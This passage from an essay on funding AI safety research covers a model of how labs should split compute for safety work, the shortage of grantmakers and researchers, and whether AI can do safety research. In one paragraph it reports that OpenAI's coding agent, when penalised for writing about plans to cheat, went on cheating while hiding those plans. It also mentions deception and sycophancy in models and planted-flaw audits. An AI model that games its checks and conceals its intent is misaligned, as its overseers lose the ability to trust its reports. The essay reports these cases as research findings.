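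In the model, holding those shares constant lowers the risk from 75 per cent to about 58. Doing more of the safety work early, with the same loss to customers, lowers it to 51 per cent. Early work helps more because the knowledge protects against everything that comes after it. Customers also lose less when safety takes a given share at the start, because the lab then has fewer chips and weaker models. If the assumed risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the early programme cuts it to 14 per cent.

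Anthropic, for example, was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in late 2026, so a 14.8 per cent share would cost it about $5.9 billion a year. Its safety compute was probably costing between $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion, so it would need to at least triple that budget. In the 75 per cent scenario, the odds of disaster would still be roughly even after that increase. Few people would call that enough, and a regulator who accepted the scenario would also have strong reasons to slow or stop the project.

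### When capability research should pay

If the chips come from capability research instead, progress slows, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. The lab also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models. Halving capability research's share of chips delays the end of the race by only about four months, because research speed depends on the square root of the compute it gets and the lab's stock of chips keeps growing.

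In the main example, moving a chip from capability research to safety removes 25 per cent more danger than moving one from customers. But it also delays the end of the race, when capability research no longer needs its chips. If customers can use those chips straight away, they lose a lot from the delay, and it is better to take chips for safety from customers during the race. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, customers lose little from the delay, and some chips should come from capability research too. In the example, capability research should contribute if customers' share of chips after the race is below 63.5 per cent.

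The compute for safety work should also come from capability research when that research already takes most of the compute, because each cut to it then causes less delay. The threshold is a research share of about 64 per cent. Gan notes that at least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on things other than serving paying customers, and takes this as a sign that research is the better source there. But that 73 per cent includes free users and safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 per cent.

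The amount of compute customers have already given up also matters, because each further cut takes away a more valuable use. At three times the main example's budget, taking compute from capability research loses less value than taking it from customers, whatever happens to the research chips afterwards.

If safety research is only about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, or less, slowing down is no longer better than taking chips from customers, because the extra months of exposure to danger outweigh what the lab learns in them.

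All of these results are for a scenario. The 75 per cent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match another of the project's judgements, that a year-long pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 per cent. Gan's model, like Jones's, therefore assumes how effective safety work is. It also includes only one lab and assumes that the danger ends when the race does, although letting the danger continue barely changes who should pay.

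The comparison between two uses of the same chips is more reliable than the estimated level of risk. For example, starting early helps because knowledge lasts, and this would be true for many starting levels of risk.

### Using slower development for safety work

The AI Futures Project proposes combining limits on the speed of AI development with minimum budgets. Labs would reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, limit which models they use for AI research, and stay under a monthly ceiling on risk. The customer share would put chips to useful work while development is slow and bring in revenue.

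Dario Amodei also wants to use the extra time from slower development for safety research. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Under these laws the government could block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

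Gan's assumptions give a rough idea of the effect of such a wait. If the lab stopped for three months at the start of the 18-month race while its safety teams kept working at their usual rate, the risk would fall from 75 to about 66 per cent. A two-month stop would lower it to about 69 per cent. Amodei's wait would recur with each much stronger model, so the total effect could be larger, but a wait late in the race would prevent less of the risk.

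Time and money are partial substitutes. Twenty teams can test twenty ideas at once, but a lab that wants to know whether a model behaves well over three months of real use has to wait three months. A delay also does little good if the safety teams have few people and no chips, or if the lab uses the time to improve its products. Amodei's proposal would be stronger with a minimum budget, and the call for a third of research budgets would be stronger with some protection against a rival that skips the safety work and releases first.

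The usual objection to delay is that rivals, especially in China, would catch up. Gan's model accounts for this by limiting the delay at any stage to 12 months. The safety programmes in the main comparisons use less than half of that, so the fear of rivals is a better argument against a long pause than against the waits Amodei has in mind.

### What a programme needs besides money

An adequate programme would start with a standard, as nuclear regulation does. For example, a lab might have to show that independent teams can find at least nine in ten of the flaws planted in its models. This would be a crude substitute for a limit on the risk of catastrophe, but researchers can measure it, and the budget could rise until labs met the standard.

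Such a test could also supply the number missing from every model above. Suppose a funder gave ten teams $5 million each and ten others $20 million each to find planted flaws. If the teams with $5 million missed 45 per cent of the flaws and those with $20 million missed 40 per cent, quadrupling the money would have cut the failures by a ninth. In Jones's terms, that is an effectiveness of about 0.085, more than eight times the value in his simple example. The result would apply only to this kind of work, since finding planted flaws is very different from preventing extinction, but it would still be better than a guess between 0 and 99 per cent.

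The programme would need its own source of money too, because companies have weak reasons to pay for work that mainly benefits the public. Jones has suggested a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. If companies bought $200 billion of GPUs a year, a 5 per cent tax would raise $10 billion a year. The tax would also make safety research more expensive, so the government might refund it on chips that safety teams use. But companies would then have another reason to relabel capability work as safety research, so auditors would have to check how the chips were used.

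Any promise of compute should be specific enough for outsiders to check, which OpenAI's pledge was not. The spending should also start early, because early work protects against more of the risk. A promise to spend heavily in the fourth year is worth much less than the same promise for the first.

Finally, somebody must be able to act on the findings. Discovering a dangerous flaw lowers the risk only if the company fixes it, delays the model or limits who can use it. A lab could spend a third of its budget on safety research and still release the model on schedule, whatever the research found. The programme therefore needs a rule, agreed before the results come in, about which findings will stop a release and who has the authority to stop it.

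## Could the field use much more money well?

The field could probably use much more money well if donors spread the increase over several years. How much new money it can spend well in a given time depends mostly on people. Suppose a research group has 20 experienced staff, each of whom can train one newcomer a year, and newcomers can train others after their first year. The group can grow to 40 people after one year, 80 after two and 160 after three. A donor who offers it enough money for 160 people straight away will have to wait three years or pay for staff whom nobody has time to supervise.

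Funders have changed their minds before about what holds the field back. Until 2023, people who made grants for alignment research mostly said they had more money than promising projects. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a post from that summer based largely on word of mouth, reported that this had reversed within a month or two. FTX had collapsed in November 2022. By 2026 money was plentiful again, and funders complained of a shortage of grantmakers, the people who find projects and decide which ones to support.

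### The dispute over grantmakers

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in May 2026 that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few advisers could vet projects for them. His post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, was also a job advertisement. He estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

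Julian Hazell wrote *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) just after he left Coefficient. He says he regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. He guesses that only 30 to 60 people in the world work full-time on AI safety grantmaking, though he spent just 20 minutes on the estimate.

In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he said could each absorb an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. Alexander sometimes works for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits temporary grantmakers to look into applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient could use the same method if it works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

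Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation might still be short of money because it wanted funders other than Coefficient, was waiting in Coefficient's queue, or would do some good with the extra money but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard. He also expected the new recruits to spend most of their time on strategy and on starting organisations, which takes much longer than judging applications.

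Coefficient aims for every dollar to help people over 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to somebody earning $50,000 a year, according to 80,000 Hours. It adds that AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on rules of thumb, conversations and past results instead of calculating such returns. A project with a return of 500 would fall far short of Coefficient's standard, yet its benefits would greatly exceed its cost. Coefficient can therefore run out of projects it wants to fund while many others are still worth funding. But Alexander's five examples add up to only $50 million, about 5 per cent of what Coefficient planned to give that year, so although they are good evidence that the field could have used more money well, they are weak evidence that it could have used billions.

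Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted that the shortage existed. He calculated that roughly 1,400 safety workers and 50 grantmakers meant 28 workers per grantmaker, or fewer than three organisations of about 10 people each, and many of the 1,400 work for labs or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as "cb" replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the relevant number was how many people could work on safety if funded. Abramovitch was not convinced, and suggested that if there was more money than good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should do safety work themselves.

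Abramovitch's numbers also suggest a shortage of people to fund. If a safety worker costs $300,000 a year, $30 million pays for 100 of them. Fifty grantmakers who each gave out $30 million a year would need 5,000 workers to fund, more than three times as many as he counted. Some of the money would pay for compute, raise salaries or cover later years, but the field would still have to grow very quickly. More grantmakers would help only if they could also find or train more people to fund.

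Coefficient Giving increasingly chooses a gap in the field, recruits a founder and helps to set up an organisation. Aaron Scher, commenting in July, thought the key question was how well this approach works, and wanted much more evidence. Hazell can point to MATS but says that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe. Coefficient has since made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. A grant of that size can equal what several grantmakers would otherwise award in a year, but it is too early to judge what this one will produce.

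Coefficient's own hiring shows that the shortage is partly due to high standards. It extended the deadline for its grantmaker jobs because too few people had applied, yet there were more than 1,500 applicants, according to a rejection email that one of them later posted. Muehlhauser says Coefficient would rather leave a job unfilled than lower its standards, partly because managers' time is scarce too. That caution has a downside, because a grantmaker who costs $300,000 and makes $30 million in grants is worth hiring if their judgement makes the money go just 1 per cent further.

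Some of the delay came from procedure, which Coefficient could change within months. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It still describes staff time as the main limit on its work. Funders could also use outside reviewers more. The interpretability researcher Dan Braun says leading researchers in his field could assess far more proposals than they are asked to (*Dan Braun's Shortform*, 2026, and the discussion below it). Lightcone Commons, the funding platform launched in 2026, lets donors rely on independent evaluators and split the cost of a project with other donors.

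### Talent, pay, compute and access

Many people want to enter the field. Hazell reports that MATS admits 4 to 7 per cent of its applicants, which implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applications for a cohort of 100. MATS says more than 80 per cent of its former fellows now work full-time in AI safety and security. More places would probably produce more junior researchers within a year, although the next 100 people admitted might be weaker than the first 100.

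Experienced people are harder to find. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), admitted in an online comment that a lack of grantmakers had held back its giving. But he added that when his team looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start. Coefficient Giving says in *Project Tailwind*, its 2026 call for founders, that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". It offers a bounty for successful referrals and is paying scouts to look for candidates.

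Money can attract would-be founders quickly. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) is an organiser's account of launching a two-week programme for people who want to start safety organisations, about a week after getting the money for it. The programme received five sign-ups in the first two days, three of them spam. After five days of hard recruiting, it had 30 participants and was turning good candidates away. Nobody yet knows how many of them will start an organisation, or whether those organisations will do useful work.

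Pay is a bigger obstacle for senior researchers. Braun guesses that one independent researcher he admires could earn at least ten times as much at a lab. Closing even part of that gap costs more than the new recruit's salary, because existing staff will expect a rise too. Suppose a nonprofit pays 30 researchers $200,000 each and must raise everyone's pay to $400,000 to attract five more. Its annual wage bill rises from $6 million to $14 million, so each additional researcher costs $1.6 million a year. If the five were already doing safety research elsewhere, the field has gained little.

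People also choose labs for reasons other than pay. Joe Carlsmith spent more than six years at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, a move he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Researchers may want to work on the newest models, which they can do only at a lab. Some people are likely to leave labs after spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees will be free to sell most of their shares and more of them will be able to afford to take a nonprofit salary or start something themselves.

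Compute is the easiest shortage to fix with money. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, for example, $10 million would rent about 450 chips for a year. That is plenty for experiments on many open models, but far too little to train a frontier model. A group also needs engineers who can run large experiments, so compute grants work best for teams that already have them.

More money would help least with access to closed models. Outside researchers can usually send a frontier model questions, but they can't examine its activations or retrain it. In Anthropic's exercise with a deliberately flawed model, the only team that failed to find the flaw was the one without access to the weights and training data. Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that labs' terms of service discourage independent research, because a lab may suspend the accounts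 of people who test its model for misuse. Open models, such as the two that Thinking Machines Lab wants outsiders to study, are a partial substitute, but they won't help if a problem appears only in the most capable closed systems.

The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Shortage | What money can buy | How soon it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Grantmakers | Staff, part-time evaluators, outside reviewers | Months |
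| Junior researchers | Training places and first jobs | About a year |
| Senior researchers and founders | Higher pay, recruitment from labs and universities | Months to move one, years to train one |
| Compute | Rented chips | Days to months |
| Access to closed models | Secure facilities and legal help, but not permission | When labs agree or the law requires it |

### Can AI do the research?

If AI systems can do safety research, the field could use much more money, because donors could buy compute without waiting for people to train as researchers. There is good evidence that AI systems can do part of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 paper by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, reports that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want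 to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Each of those failures could be measured, so an agent could try a fix, check the score and try again. More compute allows more attempts at such problems. If an attempt costs $500 and one in 200 leads to a real improvement, an improvement costs $100,000 on average, less than a year's pay for one researcher. The main risk is that the score improves while the problem remains. When researchers penalised OpenAI's coding agent for writing about its plans to cheat, it stopped writing about them but went on cheating.

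AI systems are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would do as well as that model about one time in 25. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, scored below chance.

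Poor judgement matters more as ideas become easier to produce. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are good, and a judge sorts good from bad with 60 per cent accuracy. The judge will approve 60 good proposals and 360 bad ones, so only 14 per cent of the approved proposals will be good, compared with 10 per cent of the original set. At 77 per cent accuracy, the figure is 27 per cent. *TASTE* tests a slightly different task from sorting single proposals, so this is only an illustration. At either level of accuracy, people would still have to check hundreds of proposals, and the field lacks experienced people.

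Donors should therefore shift spending towards compute where somebody has already defined the problem and can measure success, as with the ten failures at Anthropic. For open-ended work, they should fund senior researchers who can choose the problems and check the results, and give each one far more compute than a researcher would have needed in 2024. Gan's study of how labs should divide their compute is a small example of this. Claude derived and checked the algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the draft, while Gan directed the work and checked all of it.

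The gains will vary even within one project. Braun estimated that better tools alone could make his research three to five times faster. After his team moved from toy models to real ones, where experiments took hours and the results were harder to interpret, he lowered the estimate to between one and a half and two times.

Cheap AI labour might also be a reason to save money. In *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast from the research group Forethought, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss the case for spending philanthropic money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, when AI would rapidly improve itself. If the price of an AI-run experiment halves every six months, a donor who waits a year can buy four times as many for the same money. This conflicts with Coefficient's case for giving early, but both can be right, because building an organisation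 takes years and buying compute doesn't. A donor could pay for people now and keep a reserve for AI labour, though the reserve would be useless if it were spent too late to avert the danger.

### Safety research that mostly tracks capability

A rapid increase in funding could also pay for work that isn't really about safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed general ability. They gave each of dozens of models a capability score based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared these scores with the models' results on safety tests. Scores for truthfulness and knowledge of ethics closely tracked capability. On some other tests, such as one of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

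A lab could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher truthfulness score as progress in safety. Users would benefit from the more truthful model, but the lab would have trained it anyway, so a safety grant that paid for it would have added nothing. Research on truthfulness could still be useful despite the correlation, since a particular method might improve truthfulness in a model of fixed ability. Funders should ask for comparisons between models of equal ability, with and without the method.

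Later work has produced better measurements. The *MASK* benchmark (2025), from several of the same researchers, separates honesty from accuracy by first finding out what a model believes and then pressing it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so a grant to improve an honesty score like this one is much less likely to pay for ordinary capability research.

Gan finds that a lab can promise a fixed share of its compute to safety research with little downside, even before anyone knows how productive that research will be, unless the research also advances capability.

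Some safety grants may do harm. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years and got a seat on its board. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post says the grant looks "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight", and takes it as a sign that AI grantmaking needs care. The grant probably did little to speed up OpenAI's work on more capable models, since the company later raised billions from other sources. But such doubts are a reason for a funder to spend time on a decision even when it has more money than it can easily give away.

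Caution can also lead funders to avoid ambitious research. Braun thinks that jobs and funding favour modest projects, partly because proposals with no early milestones, from people with no obvious record, are hard to assess. Suppose a $2 million project has a 5 per cent chance of producing something worth $200 million. On average it returns five times its cost, but a grantmaker who backs ten such projects has a 60 per cent chance that all ten will fail. That would look bad for a small funder and worse for a government agency.

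Replying to Braun, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said he was glad people had pursued the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, but that an air of ambition had made interpretability research worse. A funder could act on both views by backing a few long projects with little chance of success and requiring their leaders to state in advance what result would make them stop.

### What happened when other fields grew quickly

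The best-known case of rapid growth in research funding is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Congress doubled its budget from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, then almost stopped increasing it. Universities had hired staff and built laboratories during the doubling, so applications kept rising. The success rate for research grant applications fell from about 30 per cent in 2003 to about 20 per cent in 2006.

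A funder can cause a crash like this without cutting its budget. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on four-year grants that each cost $1 million a year. A quarter of its 100 grants end every year, so it can make 25 new ones. If its budget jumps to $200 million, it can make 125 new grants that year. The next year its budget is still $200 million and 25 grants end, so it can make only 25 new ones. A researcher who finishes training in the second year faces a much harder market than one who finished in the first.

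*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) concluded that the slowdown in NIH funding had caused a career crisis for young researchers, and argued for steadier growth. But the extra money wasn't wasted. Azoulay and colleagues (2019) compared research areas that got more or less NIH money because of quirks in its funding rules, and found that an additional $10 million led to 2.7 more private-sector patents. AI safety, however, lacks the thousands of established laboratories that could use extra money in medical research.

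Established laboratories also help to explain the success of Fast Grants, a private fund for Covid-19 research that began in April 2020. *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), by its founders Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu, describes how about 20 reviewers dealt with some 4,000 applications in the first week and made the first awards within 48 hours. The fund gave more than $50 million in about 260 grants. In a survey, 64 per cent of recipients said the work would not have happened without the money. This supports Alexander's view that good reviewers can move money quickly. But virologists already had laboratories and training when the pandemic began, whereas AI safety funders often have to help create an organisation before they can support it.

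Coefficient's AI giving is on course to grow almost sixfold between 2024 and 2026, far faster than the NIH's budget, which grew by about 15 per cent a year during its boom. Much of the new money comes as grants that will run out together. Redwood's two-year grant and Epoch AI's three-year one will need replacing before the end of the decade. Epoch's averages about $23 million a year, compared with less than $9 million a year over the previous four years, so a return to the old level would force it to cut much of its staff. Donors could reduce that risk by staggering renewals and putting part of any windfall into reserves. But a donor who expects the greatest danger within three years might reasonably spend the money now and accept the risk.
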